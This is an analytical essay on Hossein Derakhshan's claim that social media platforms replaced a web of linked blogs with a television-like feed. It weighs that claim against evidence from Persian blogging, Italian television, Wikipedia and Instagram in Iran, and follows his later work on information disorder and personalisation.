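# Hossein Derakhshan's argument that social media turned the web into television

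## The 2015 essay: from linked blogs to the feed

Hossein Derakhshan, born in Tehran in 1975, is an Iranian-Canadian writer and media researcher. In "The Web We Have to Save", an essay published in the online magazine Matter in July 2015, he argued that companies such as Facebook had replaced a web of independent, linked sites with something much closer to television. He has restated and revised the argument several times since.

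Derakhshan wrote a newspaper column on technology in Tehran before he moved to Toronto in late 2000. He says in *Death of Hyperlink* that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he read Americans' online diaries to learn what the day had meant to them, and then started his own blog. His guide to blogging in Persian set off a surge, and by 2004 Iran was among the five countries with the most bloggers, according to DW's *Iran's 'blogfather'* (2016). By 2008 about 20,000 people a day read his blog, although the Iranian state blocked it at home. The authorities arrested him in Tehran that November, and a court later sentenced him to 19 and a half years in prison. Index on Censorship (2010) reported that the charges included managing "obscene websites" and cooperating with hostile states (he had travelled to Israel). Iran's supreme leader pardoned him in November 2014. He had gone to prison a year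 after the first iPhone came out, so he missed the years when smartphones and social networks took over.

The kind of blog he left behind is a website where the owner posts dated entries, newest first. Many blogs carried a blogroll, a standing list of other sites the owner thought worth reading. A blogger who wanted to answer someone else's post would quote it and link to it. In *Why the Web Is Dying*, Derakhshan told Maiello that comments were a conversation between readers and authors, while links were a conversation among authors. In *The Six Year Transformation*, Newport describes how a reader might start at a familiar site and, a few dozen clicks later, find a writer they would never otherwise have found. A feed involves much less moving between sites. The user opens one app, and the company that runs it chooses and orders the posts.

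### The link as a gaze

Derakhshan's first claim is that a link transfers power. He calls the link a "gaze" through which a large site brings a small one to life. A page that nobody looks at, he argues, has no power to pass on, however many links it contains. A link sends readers to a page and also raises it in search results, because search engines count incoming links as a sign that a page matters.

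His evidence is his own blog. In 2008, he writes, anyone he linked to got a sudden and serious jump in traffic, and he could "empower or embarrass anyone". After his release he posted a link to one of his stories on Facebook, and it got three likes.

The contrast between thousands of readers in 2008 and three likes on Facebook is vivid, but it is a poor measurement because likes don't count visits. The 2008 links also came from a seven-year-old site with a large and loyal readership, whereas Derakhshan posted the Facebook link after six years offline. Some of the drop must be due to his absence, but we can't tell how much from the anecdote.

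The story also fits poorly with his picture of the old web as decentralised, because a writer who can make or embarrass anyone with one link is a hub. Derakhshan told Maiello that his huge blogroll had become the place where many Iranians began their daily surfing. Mike the Mad Biologist (2015), in *The Death of Links*, liked the essay but saw a different problem. His own traffic was higher than ever, but he had noticed that the top blogs now formed a closed loop and seldom linked to smaller ones. Links can lose their value in this way even without Facebook.

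Derakhshan's case against the platforms is stronger when he discusses their design. He argues that social networks treat a link as just another object, like a photo, for others to like or ignore. They encourage users to post a single link and usually do not allow several within a piece of text. He adds that they favour whatever people post to them directly, and gives the example of a photographer friend. Pictures the friend uploaded to Facebook collected many likes, which put them in front of more people, who added more likes. When he posted a Facebook link to the same picture on his own blog, few people saw it. This is better evidence than the three likes because the photographer and the picture stay the same and only the location changes, but it is still one man's report.

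Platforms have a clear commercial motive for discouraging links, since they do not want their users to leave, as Derakhshan put it in Nieman Storyboard's *5(ish) Questions* (2017). A little over three months after the essay, Ingram (2015), in *Facebook, Twitter and the death of the link*, gave new examples of platforms keeping readers inside. Facebook's Instant Articles placed newspaper stories inside its own app. The Washington Post published everything that way, and when a Facebook user tried to link to the Post's website, the link could change to one for the Instant Article. On Twitter's Moments, a digest of the news, the link to the underlying story was three clicks deep. Facebook's stated aim was faster loading, and publishers could keep selling advertising, but they lost the visits to their own sites. In late 2015, when Nachawati Rego interviewed him for the Association for Progressive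 Communications and asked what had replaced the link as currency, Derakhshan answered "dollars", saying that networks increasingly made people pay to reach a larger audience.

### The Stream and the loss of diversity

Derakhshan calls the new arrangement the Stream. He writes that its algorithms equate newness and popularity with importance, and that they show people more of what they have already liked. It matters which of these three reasons for promoting a post causes the harm.

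Of the features Derakhshan blames, newness is the least convincing, because blogs also put the newest entry first. Reece (2016), in *Hyperlinks and saving the web*, agreed with him about links but not about the stream, which he took to mean a list of short posts in reverse chronological order. He thought it a good design and wanted independent blogs to take it back from Twitter. This is a fair defence of chronological order, but it doesn't address ranking by popularity and taste. Nieman Lab's *The return to now* (2017) points out that even a chronological feed ranks its posts, with time as the dominant variable, and leaves the user to unfollow anyone tiresome. Ranking on the Facebook model spread to most of the other big platforms only in the two years before that article. Derakhshan's July 2015 account of opening "Twitter or Facebook" and finding that algorithms had picked everything was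 therefore fairly accurate for Facebook but somewhat early for Twitter.

Derakhshan complains that all this made the web less diverse. But ranking by popularity and ranking by taste reduce diversity in different ways, and each partly offsets the harm the other does. Popularity ranking reduces the number of voices heard at all, while taste ranking narrows the range each person hears. Suppose a thousand posts appear in a day and each user sees fifty. If the platform ranks by popularity alone, everyone sees the same fifty, and an obscure poetry blog reaches nobody. If it ranks by past likes alone, the blog reaches people who like poetry, but they see little else.

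A feed that mixes the two signals could still cause both harms, by showing each group only the most popular posts of its own kind. Whether a real feed did so in 2015 depended on how the company weighted the signals, which companies kept secret. Derakhshan asserts that it happened without demonstrating it. His comparison with television has the same problem, because a broadcaster shows everyone the same programme, while he describes logging on to Facebook as starting "my personal television".

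Derakhshan also gave some evidence against his own argument. In The World's *After six years in prison, an Iranian blogger sees a very different* (2016), he said that people would be surprised by the diversity of opinion on social networks, even from within Iran. Links between blogs did not reliably connect people with different views either. *Whither Blogestan* (Giacobino, Abadpour and colleagues, 2014), a study of Persian blogging, includes a foreword by John Kelly, whose team had mapped the Persian blog network every year since 2008. His maps showed opposition politics, poetry and secular culture on one side of a broad divide, and conservative politics and religion on the other. Pro-government religious blogs had grown in number, but the bloggers seemed to Kelly to be talking mainly to each other.

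Derakhshan objects to the ranking rules that platforms chose, and he thinks feeds could work differently. He told Maiello that there could be many kinds of stream, with open algorithms and a setting that let users ask to be challenged rather than comforted.

### Control, surveillance and the decline of text

The essay then discusses how centralisation affects writers. A blogger with a domain name can move to another host and keep the address, archive and incoming links. A Facebook page's address belongs to Facebook, and the page's owner depends on the company for everything published there.

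Derakhshan had his own site on a foreign host, but most Persian bloggers never had the independence he described. Of the 24,205 blogs that Giacobino and colleagues examined, about 70 percent were on a single hosting service, Blogfa. Its founder lived in Iran and received government orders to block blogs, by his own account sometimes a hundred or more in a day. Blogfa had removed nearly 4 percent of its blogs in the sample.

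Global Voices' *After 6 Years in Jail, the Iranian ‘Blogfather’ Says Today's Internet Has* (2015) quotes a passage in which Derakhshan writes that states that cooperate with Facebook and Twitter know much more about their citizens than Iran does, because Iran controls its network tightly but has no legal access to the companies. The claim surprised many readers, coming from a former political prisoner. Yet the open web had hardly protected him. He told Nieman Storyboard that the charges against him came mostly from his blog posts of 2001 to 2008. Another Iranian writer, in an account of the Blogestan study for Good Authority, recalled interrogators producing a stack of printed posts with passages highlighted. Platforms add a record of what people like, share and search for, even when they publish nothing. This record gives a state with legal access to the companies much more to work with,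 though Iran managed to jail bloggers without it.

The last change Derakhshan describes is the decline of text, which he suspects may be the deepest. People had moved from web magazines to blogs, then to Facebook and Twitter, and now to video and Instagram. The web had begun as a "books-internet" and was becoming a "television-internet", which he calls "linear, passive, programmed and inward-looking". He later used the critic Neil Postman's theory of television to explain why this should matter.

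None of those four adjectives is about pictures. All four can describe a feed made entirely of text, and a page full of video can still have many links to other sites. The essay therefore treats two arguments as one. The first is about who chooses what people see and the second is about whether people read or watch, and either could be right without the other.

Derakhshan asks in the essay whether people's habits are changing by themselves or whether people are following the new rules of social networks. He says he doesn't know and that researchers should find out. The answer matters because if habits drive the change, platforms are largely giving people what they already wanted, and restoring links would not bring readers back. By 2017 he was leaning toward that explanation. He told Nieman Storyboard that larger social forces lay behind the shift. Overworked people want entertainment in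 their free time, he said, and government cuts to public education leave fewer people able to read anything difficult.

### What happened to the Persian blogs

The decline of Persian-language blogging offers a partial test of Derakhshan's argument. Giacobino and colleagues studied it in 2013, while he was still in prison. They surveyed 165 blog readers, interviewed 20 bloggers and checked which of the blogs in Kelly's maps were still online. Only about a fifth of the prominent blogs of 2008 and 2009 were.

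The researchers saw the state as central to this decline. Nearly half of the reformist blogs in the sample had been filtered by the government or removed by their hosts, compared with 2.8 percent of the conservative ones. In 2013, 30 percent of the filtered blogs were still active, compared with 45 percent of the others. Some bloggers had emigrated and lost touch with their audience, and others had left university and found that blogging did not pay. The closure of Google Reader, which had let Iranians follow censored blogs, also did damage. In the essay, Derakhshan attributes the death of blogs to platforms and says little about these other causes.

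Social networks were still among the most important causes. When the survey's respondents first read blogs, 68.2 percent went to them directly. By 2013 only 30.6 percent did, and 47.3 percent arrived through social media. Discussion had also moved to social media, and bloggers complained that the networks had become the de facto owners of their work. These findings fit Derakhshan's account. The responses about how much people read fit it less well, since 30.9 percent said social media had led them to read blogs less and 28.5 percent said it had led them to read more. The survey probably understates the loss of readers, because it went out through bloggers' own networks and nearly all its respondents still read blogs.

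### Earlier critics and the Guardian version

Much of Derakhshan's argument was already in circulation before his essay appeared. In 2010, on the web's twentieth anniversary, its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, published a warning about threats to it. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Is Apple helping kill the Web?*, lists social networks' walled gardens and magazines' smartphone apps among the threats Berners-Lee named, and Silicon UK quotes his description of each networking site as a silo. Global Voices, reporting on Derakhshan's essay in the week it appeared, noted that Rebecca MacKinnon, Jillian York and Zeynep Tufekci had been criticising the power of the same companies for years. The term "the stream" was also borrowed. The technology journalist Erick Schonfeld had used it with enthusiasm in 2009. By the end of 2013, Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic was sick of the stream, and Time's *Should We Say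 Goodbye to the Stream?* reports his complaint that the demand for constant newness had thousands of people churning out rubbish.

The closest forerunner is *The Web We Lost* (Dash, 2012). Anil Dash, an early American blogger, described a web on which people expected to own their site, take their data elsewhere and see who had linked to them. He argued that closed networks had led a generation to expect less. Unlike Derakhshan, Dash thought that Google had corrupted links by 2007, when its advertising business had given them a cash value and they stopped being purely a means of expression. On that account, links were already compromised while Derakhshan was still at the height of his influence.

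Derakhshan added the comparison with television. His six-year gap let him see as one abrupt change what everyone else had lived through gradually, and it also helped the essay spread. The Guardian ran a version on 29 December 2015. A week later, Thompson (2016) sent the link to a mailing list of the web's standards body, and the web address preserves the blunter headline that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter "are killing the web".

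The argument hardly changed. One reader in *(It used to be) a game of links* (2015), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter the next day, took the Guardian text for an adaptation of the earlier essay. The new text did make the point about design more precise. Derakhshan had written in July that social networks left links "objectivized, isolated, stripped of their powers", and in December he gave the reason, that links are "relations between objects" rather than objects.

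## The comparison with television, 2016–2017

Between the summer of 2016 and the end of 2017, Derakhshan published four short pieces on why it matters if the web turns into television. The theory behind them comes from the 1985 book *Amusing Ourselves to Death* by Neil Postman, a media scholar at New York University.

Postman argued that each medium favours some kinds of thinking over others. A printed page consists of statements in a fixed order, so a reader has to keep the earlier ones in mind while judging the later ones, and can turn back to check whether they agree. Postman thought that a society which argued in print carried these habits into speech. He called such a society a typographic culture. One of his examples is an 1854 debate in Peoria, Illinois. Stephen Douglas spoke for three hours, and Abraham Lincoln then suggested that the audience go home for dinner and come back for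 four more hours.

Postman argued that television favours whatever is good to watch. It also cuts the news into short, unrelated items, so a newsreader can finish reporting an earthquake, say "Now... this" and move on to a commercial. He called the result disinformation, meaning fragmented or irrelevant information that makes people feel informed but misleads them, even when nobody lies. He worried that television made news, politics and religion entertaining, but he didn't object to its junk, which he thought threatened nobody.

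The theory rests on history and examples, and Postman chose examples that made print look good. In the same decades that crowds sat through seven hours of debate, cheap American newspapers were publishing stories of crime and scandal, and at least one long hoax about life on the moon.

### Demagogues and the new illiterates

Derakhshan wrote the first piece, "Text vs. World Trumps", soon after Britain voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union. IBTimes UK published nearly the same text under the title *The emerging illiterate class is hooked on Facebook videos*. On his own site, he writes that Postman "showed" how television had downgraded public debate. The IBTimes UK version uses "posited", which is more accurate.

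Derakhshan argues that television has reduced politics to a reality show in which candidates compete for viewers' gaze, which in many countries automatically turns into votes. He says Donald Trump had mastered the format and got his publicity free. In his view, the internet had been the last public space where words came first, and video was now displacing them. He expects the ability to communicate in writing to become the privilege of a small elite, as in the Middle Ages, and everyone else to become "21st century illiterates" who rely mainly on images, videos and emojis. He also told Maiello that modern democracy was founded on text literacy and that going back to images was "a regression in history".

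He offers little evidence for this forecast. He had noticed that young people seemed uneasy reading anything over 140 characters, and he cites Oxford University research showing that people were watching more online video in most of the world, though not in northern Europe. But people can watch more video without losing the ability to read. Facebook users read and type every day, whereas most medieval peasants couldn't read. The more modest worry that fewer people will have the patience for a long argument is more plausible and closer to Postman's view. Testing it would require evidence of what people read and how well they understand it.

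Derakhshan's main example is the British referendum. Broadcasters followed the impartiality rules and gave both sides equal time, but he suggests the debates did not cover the subject adequately. The Leave campaign claimed that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, money it could spend on health care. Many people had debunked this on the web and in print, but Derakhshan says that talking about numbers is "always boring and useless on television". The example is weakened because the claim appeared most famously as a written sentence on the side of a campaign bus.

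### Shared television and personal feeds

Derakhshan expanded the argument in *Social Media Is Killing Discourse Because It's Too Much Like TV* (2016), published in MIT Technology Review three weeks after Trump won the American election. People who blamed social media for the result often meant fake news. Derakhshan replied that even if Facebook fixed the algorithms that promote phony stories, a larger problem would remain, because true stories can also be disinformation by Postman's definition.

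This essay adds the claim that social media is worse than television. Human editors choose television news and have to make it entertaining, but they don't fit it to each viewer, so people still see things that challenge them. A social media feed adjusts to its user. The company behind it makes money from the time people spend there, and Derakhshan reasons that nobody wants to linger where everyone seems "negative, mean, and disapproving", so the company gives people what they find comfortable. Without contact or challenge from outside, their emotions become more radical and society fragments.

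The argument is weak where it assumes that a feed designed to maximise time spent will show people what they find comfortable. Many people stay in an argument because it makes them angry, and a company that sells attention has no reason to prefer contented users to furious ones. If anger keeps people online longer, a personalised feed will show them plenty of their opponents' most infuriating posts. That might be as bad for democracy as a comfortable feed, but more exposure to opposing views would not fix it.

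A short reply in the magazine The New Atlantis questioned the emphasis on images. The writer argued that much of the harm in the 2016 election came from text, that Trump rarely used images in his tweets, and that Instagram, which is mostly pictures, had the least abuse and misinformation of the major platforms. The writer blamed designs that promote novelty, instant response and the quick spread of lies. The claim about Instagram is an impression, but the point about Trump's tweets is hard to dismiss if the danger is supposed to come from pictures. Derakhshan could answer that a tweet is as short and disconnected as a television news item, so it has none of the virtues Postman saw in print. But that would be a large concession, because what matters would then be whether people meet connected arguments, and they can do that in a long documentary as well as in a book.

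Derakhshan's remedies include reading, writing and linking more, and watching fewer videos. To counter the ranking, he proposes that users follow pages the platform hasn't suggested and "confuse their algorithms by liking what we dislike". He also wants platforms to disclose parts of their algorithms, let users customise them, and replace the like and dislike buttons with agree and disagree, or trust and suspect.

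Liking posts one dislikes could backfire because platforms also treat likes as a sign of popularity. A user who likes a demagogue's post to broaden their own feed helps push it into other people's. The trust button is a better idea because users would use it to judge the post, although partisans would presumably mark whatever the other side wrote as suspect.

Derakhshan also concedes that media cannot create a Trump and can only "twist, divert, or disrupt". He argues that Trump, Berlusconi and Brexit would not have happened without growing inequality, a shrinking middle class and jobs under threat from globalisation. He had made a much stronger claim in the summer, when he called the shift to video a threat to civilisation.

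### What entertainment television did to Italian voters

Silvio Berlusconi's career offers a way to test television's influence on voters. He built a commercial network, Mediaset, in the 1980s and entered politics only in late 1993. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, asked whether people who could watch Mediaset early were more likely to vote for him later. Until 1991 the network had no news programmes. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, while the state broadcaster, RAI, concentrated on news, education and political talk. Any effect of watching Mediaset in those early years must therefore have come from entertainment.

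In their working paper of March 2017, Durante and colleagues start with the 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset operated in 1985, when about half the population could get a good signal. Five years later 98 percent could. Berlusconi had acquired the transmitters along with local stations, so he is unlikely to have placed them with elections in mind. Towns with good reception could still differ from others, for instance by being richer. To deal with this, the researchers calculated the actual signal in each of about 8,100 municipalities, and also the signal each would have received with no mountains in the way. They then estimated this equation:

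Vote = β × Signal + γ × SignalFree + controls + area effects

Vote is a party's share of the vote in a municipality. SignalFree, the signal a place would receive without mountains, accounts for the power and distance of the transmitters. The area effects limit the comparison to places in the same electoral district and local labour market, and the controls include altitude, income and schooling. β mostly reflects chance differences in signal, such as when a hill blocks reception in one town but not the next. Signal strength in 1985 had no clear relation to how these places voted from 1976 to 1992, which suggests the method works.

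A signal one standard deviation stronger gave Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994. The effect was still about one point in 2008. By 2013 it had disappeared, but the same places gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a populist party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. Since nearly everyone had Mediaset by 1990, these figures reflect only about three extra years of exposure. If the effect grows in proportion to the years of exposure, Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994 without the entertainment of the 1980s. The researchers estimate that this small difference was worth 18 seats to Berlusconi's coalition.

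In survey data, the effect appears almost entirely in two age groups. A stronger signal raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by about 8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985, and by about 10 among those who were 55 or older. The children grew up less interested in politics, and as adults they scored lower in numeracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in literacy, by about a fifth. The literacy result matters more for an argument about text but is less certain, significant only at the 10 percent level. The older viewers stayed loyal to Mediaset. When it introduced newscasts, which favoured Berlusconi, these viewers were 16.6 percentage points more likely to use them as their main source of news.

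The study is good evidence for Derakhshan's premise that entertainment with no political content can make people more open to populists decades later. It does little to show that television as a medium does the damage, because every town in the study already had television and the researchers compared more light entertainment with less. They also cite earlier work in which educational programmes helped children. The result counts against Postman's view that television's junk was harmless.

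The older viewers' loyalty weakens the contrast between television and feeds. Human editors chose Mediaset's news and showed everyone the same bulletin, but viewers still got a slanted account that suited their habits. Berlusconi's appeal didn't depend only on images, either. Tesei says in Good Authority's *Junk television promoted populist politics long before Fox News and Trump* that Forza Italia's manifestos were easier to read than other parties', and that Berlusconi used more everyday words on a political talk show.

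The researchers differ on how far the finding applies outside Italy. Tesei warned that 1980s Italy was very different from today's America or Britain, and that phones and social media had changed the media landscape. Durante was bolder in the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), describing Italy as 20 years ahead of many other countries. Tesei's caution seems right, since the study has no data on social media feeds.

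### Wikipedia's missing editors

Derakhshan's third piece, "How Social Media Endangers Knowledge", appeared in Wired in October 2017 and applied the argument to Wikipedia. The site's number of contributors was levelling off. He took this as a sign that people were losing interest in knowledge, and he blamed social networks for bringing television's values to the web.

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked too early to fit Derakhshan's argument. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) puts the peak at 56,400 in March 2007. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, counted 54,510 in the same month, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. Facebook had opened to the general public only six months earlier, and Instagram did not exist. Derakhshan was still blogging, in what he remembers as the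 good years of the open web, and would not go to prison for another 20 months.

Halfaker and colleagues blame the way Wikipedia treated newcomers. Contributors had joined in large numbers between 2004 and 2007, many of them vandals, and established editors responded with stricter rules and with software that could reject an edit in seconds. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users got their first message from an automated tool, often a warning. Among newcomers whose first edits looked like honest attempts to help, the researchers found that fewer and fewer were still editing at least two months later, and that those whose edits had been rejected were the most likely to leave.

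Only 0.36 percent of the encyclopedia's articles had earned a "good" rating, which Halfaker and colleagues cite against the rival explanation that it was nearly finished and needed fewer people. Their evidence that outside attractions didn't draw people away is less complete. The share of newcomers who meant well held steady, but that could happen even if fewer people turned up. Still, *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) reports that other researchers found similar patterns, with similar explanations, in a sample of 740 wikis on the hosting site Wikia. That makes the troubles of a growing volunteer community a better explanation for the original fall than anything Facebook did.

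English Wikipedia was down to about 31,000 active editors in the summer of 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013). Social media may have made it harder for the site to recover. In the same article, published four years before the Wired essay, the internet scholar Clay Shirky says that people used to personal feeds and self-contained apps will struggle to see why they should contribute to something like Wikipedia.

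Later figures are consistent with this. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, reports that new Wikipedia registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Henner, a former chair of Wikimedia's board, thinks the deeper cause is a generation that scrolls instead of searching, which is close to Derakhshan's view. But registrations alone can't show why people stayed away, and Henner also points out that Wikipedia offers little in the languages of the billions who have come online since 2016.

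### "Television has won"

The last and bluntest piece is Nieman Lab's *Television has won*, dated 20 December 2017. Derakhshan writes that the internet used to be something people read and that in 2018 it "will officially be something you watch". He calls it a "neo-TV", nearly the same term as the "neo television" Umberto Eco had used for Mediaset in the 1980s.

Much of the piece is about business. Online publishers had adopted television's commercial breaks, product placement and monthly subscriptions, while advertising beside text was collapsing. Publishers also depended on Facebook or YouTube to reach an audience, much as a television producer depends on a cable company, whereas newspapers had owned their presses and delivery systems. This is his best parallel, and it would hold even if publishers posted only text. His comparison between prime time and the need to choose when to post on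 social media is weaker, because newspapers also timed their editions for when people were free to read.

Derakhshan adds that critics of publishers' move into video object mostly to short videos, and that everyone is spending heavily on long ones. He offers this as proof that television has won. But a long film can develop an argument, so the trend counts against Postman's complaint that television breaks everything into fragments.

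Like the Wired essay, "Television has won" treats the internet and the web as the same thing. The internet is the network that carries email, phone apps and streamed films. The web is one service that runs on it, made up of linked pages that people open in a browser. Video can therefore grow on the internet without replacing anything on the web. When a household drops cable and streams the same dramas over broadband, the internet becomes more like television, but the household reads no less on the web. To show that television had beaten the web, Derakhshan would need evidence that people were reading less there, and the spread of video doesn't establish that.

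## Supporters, critics and Derakhshan's own revisions, 2015–2024

Most writers who took up Derakhshan's argument used either the part about links or the part about television. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about distraction, left television out. He quotes the 2015 essay on the hyperlink and the Stream, and concludes that people lost the chance to come across radical or unfamiliar ideas. In the comments, one reader said that bloggers had themselves grown reluctant to link to other sites, for fear of lowering their own Google rankings. Another, who follows blogs through RSS, a system that collects new posts from sites the user has picked, called this personal feed wonderful. RSS feeds still send people to independent sites, so being a feed alone doesn't explain what is wrong with the Stream.

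Mathew Ingram wrote about the death of the link in 2015, but later focused more on television. In *Here's One Reason Why Facebook and Twitter Aren't Good for News*, Ingram (2016) adopted Derakhshan's claim that social media favours emotion over thought and used it to explain the spread of fake news. He added that people share things to show which group they belong to, and that posts spread when they provoke a strong feeling, an idea he took from BuzzFeed's founder, Jonah Peretti. Neither point depends on pictures. Ingram also said the networks had noticed how rarely users clicked on links. If so, the companies were partly responding to their users' behaviour when they played links down.

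In *the medium is the message* (2017), Harold Jarche responded to the Wired essay's claim that knowledge itself was in danger. Jarche wrote that people must get better at managing their own knowledge and need professional networks to help them make sense of things. Ingram also ended by advising readers to be more discriminating. This advice mostly helps people who are already careful. Derakhshan had blamed overwork and poor schooling for the decline of reading, and the people who suffer most from these have the least time to manage their knowledge.

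Global Voices, for which Derakhshan had once written, thought his essay stood out because he tied familiar complaints about the platforms to his own life. But his life story may also lead readers to suspect that he mistook the loss of his own audience for the decline of the web.

He partly answered that suspicion in 2017, when he told Nieman Storyboard that he had nothing against social networks as such and that Twitter was still a blogging platform. As a blogger he never knew who his readers were, and he found it "fantastic" that he now did. He worried about the effect on writers. Instant approval is addictive, he said, and it teaches people to please an audience before they have thought anything through, which was his definition of demagogy. This argument doesn't depend on how many readers he lost. But bloggers also watched their visitor counts and comments, so the difference is one of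 degree.

### Instagram in Iran

Feeds also gave an audience to people who had never kept a blog. In 2019 a writer for Fair Observer described Iranians who used Instagram to attack corruption and nepotism while professing loyalty to the 1979 revolution. One account posted videos of ordinary people phoning officials and demanding that they obey a new law on compulsory retirement. A clergyman's posts about a university project that encroached on a village stirred up enough people that the judiciary had to intervene. Some television hosts held live debates on Instagram because their own programmes did not give viewers what they wanted.

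These cases were hand-picked, but they are hard to reconcile with Derakhshan's view of image platforms as entertainment. People were using photos and video to argue about public affairs, and in the last case they had left television to do it. They also didn't need links, because they could reach the right audience with a well-chosen hashtag.

Derakhshan had already told Nieman Storyboard why he didn't accept hashtags as a replacement for links. A link joins two specific pages, and a person has usually chosen the target. A hashtag groups a post with everything else that carries the same label, so in his view it classifies posts rather than connecting them, and comforts readers when a link might have surprised them. He is right about how the two work, but the Iranian hashtag campaigns suggest that a shared label can also bring strangers together to challenge someone powerful.

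In the 2015 essay, Derakhshan wrote that the web had once been serious enough to land him in jail but now felt like little more than entertainment, so much so that Iran didn't bother to block Instagram. Iran had, however, been blocking Facebook and Twitter since 2009. It later came to see Instagram as a threat too, and blocked it and the messaging app Telegram in early 2018 during a wave of protests.

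Derakhshan reported those blocks himself in *Rouhani's Last Blow*, an article on his own site. He also gave a different reason why Instagram had stayed open for so long, saying that President Hassan Rouhani, who took office in 2013, had kept hardliners from blocking it. If Instagram needed a president's protection, some powerful people must have taken it seriously all along. The 2018 block on Instagram was short, but the authorities blocked it again in September 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody, and that block lasted for years.

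The blocks show that Derakhshan's remark was wrong, but they are weaker evidence against his wider argument. Governments block platforms because they fear what people might organise there, and people can organise without reasoning well.

### Sharing as a performance

Angela Phillips, a professor of journalism at Goldsmiths, University of London, called the term "post-truth" alarmist in *Beyond ‘post-truth’*, an essay based on a lecture she gave in October 2016. She complained that alarming headlines reduce complex ideas to half-understood slogans. She wasn't writing about Derakhshan, but the complaint fits his phrase "21st century illiterates" well enough.

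He came to share some of her impatience with slogans. In November 2017 he and Claire Wardle, a researcher who led the anti-misinformation group First Draft, rejected the phrase "fake news" as too crude, and as a weapon that politicians were using against the press. The two had just written *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe. In it, disinformation means false information that someone creates deliberately to do harm. A year earlier Derakhshan had used Postman's much wider definition, which includes true stories. The narrower one is easier to apply, but it leaves out what Postman worried about most. (Derakhshan hadn't given up slogans either. "Television has won" came out less than six weeks after the article with Wardle.)

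In *How did the news go ‘fake’?* (2017), Wardle and Derakhshan ask why people pass on false stories. Before social media, they write, only close family and friends knew what someone read or watched. They argue that following the news has become a performance of one's class and politics, because many people can now see one's likes and follows. They borrow the idea of life as theatre from the sociologist Erving Goffman.

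*Information Disorder*, the 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Derakhshan, draws on the media scholar James Carey's distinction between two views of communication. On the transmission view, a message carries information from sender to receiver. On the ritual view, reading a newspaper is more like attending mass, because readers take part in a drama that confirms how they already see the world. Someone who shares a false story about a politician they hate has, on the transmission view, made a factual mistake, and a label marking the story as disputed should help. On the ritual view, they were mainly telling their friends whose side they are on, and the label doesn't address that motive.

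This is a better account of sharing than the one Derakhshan gave in 2016, when he thought platforms fed people what was comfortable. But it weakens his use of Postman, because Carey was describing newspapers. If people already read print to have their view of the world confirmed, print readers were less rational than Postman thought, and the move from text to images explains less of what went wrong.

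The new account also undermines his earlier advice to "like" posts one dislikes. He and Wardle pointed out that it is jarring when Twitter shows you that your most ardently Trump-hating friend has just liked one of Trump's tweets. Few people will broaden their feeds if they have to explain themselves to everyone they know. The "trust" and "suspect" buttons he wanted would have the same problem if others could see who pressed them.

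Wardle and Derakhshan don't measure how much sharing is signalling, and people signalled in public before social media, for example by carrying a newspaper onto a train. A platform could test the idea by hiding likes and seeing whether people follow a wider range of accounts. X, formerly Twitter, made likes private in 2024.

### From news to drama

Derakhshan spent 2018 on a research fellowship at Harvard, and that December he argued in Nieman Lab that news itself was dying. Carey had described news as an invention of the telegraph age, when reports could first travel faster than people and newly literate readers used them to find their place in a much larger world. Derakhshan argued that satellite television, cheap flights and the internet now served that purpose, while Netflix and video games gave people other things to discuss at breakfast. He thought short reports would increasingly come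 straight from politicians and the police, and that few people would pay for them. Long nonfiction books, documentaries and podcasts were holding or gaining audiences, so he wanted journalists to turn to drama and experiment with forms taken from theatre, cinema and dance.

This recommendation is strange coming from someone who had spent three years defending reason against emotion. In Nieman Lab's *AI can't conjure up an Errol Morris* (2019), he defines news as "short-form rational factual narratives" and factual drama as "long-form affective narratives". By his own definitions, he was asking journalists to give up the rational form for the emotional one. He said they should resist propaganda and entertainment, but did not explain how someone trying to move an audience could do that.

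The change makes more sense if he valued print for its length and the way it connects facts. Postman thought the telegraph began supplying people with disconnected facts and television completed the process. On that view, short news was already part of the problem, though Derakhshan would have to stop objecting to video itself.

In the 2019 article, Derakhshan also predicts that artificial intelligence will kill most of the remaining newsroom jobs. He cites a London School of Economics report on how 71 news organisations were using AI to gather, produce and distribute news. A list of uses doesn't show how many jobs will be lost, and he doesn't say when he expects the losses. He says AI can never replace people like the documentary maker Errol Morris and the reporter Bob Woodward, because machine learning relies on mathematics, while emotion lies outside reason.

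This doesn't follow. A program can learn from examples what moves people without feeling anything, and language models now write moving stories. Derakhshan had himself argued in 2016 that ranking algorithms, which are also mathematics, were radicalising people's emotions. A better argument would have been that Woodward's books depend on officials confiding in him, and they might not confide in a machine.

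### Prime time on the phone

Derakhshan completed a master's degree at the LSE in 2019, and his dissertation earned a distinction, according to the LSE's profile page, *Hossein Derakhshan*. "Post-Television Prime Time", the dissertation, returned to his comparison between prime time and social media. He interviewed people in depth about their habits with phones and other mobile devices and had them briefly think aloud, choosing participants who suited the question rather than a random sample. He sorted what they said into three main themes: daily routines, shared routines and the meanings people gave to them.

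Derakhshan reports in his abstract that new routines had appeared, but that the ways people used their devices, and what this use meant to them, were still similar to those of the television era. The single evening prime time seemed outdated, and in its place he found many smaller prime times spread through the day.

This supports the comparison with television, but only for people's habits. Derakhshan divides television into a technology, a cultural form and a social practice, and he studied the practice. Someone might use the hours they once spent watching television to read long articles on their phone. Postman worried about how a medium affects thinking, which these interviews weren't designed to test. If everyone has their own prime time, people no longer watch together, a small change that matters more for Derakhshan's later work.

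### From images to tailoring

By December 2020 he had made that loss his main subject. In Nieman Lab's *Mass personalization of truth*, he describes mass personalisation as an automated process that uses data about people to divide them into ever smaller groups and predict what each person needs or wants. Marketers had dreamed of a "market of one", but he feared a "society of one", in which people lack the shared ground to judge whether a court or an employer is treating them fairly.

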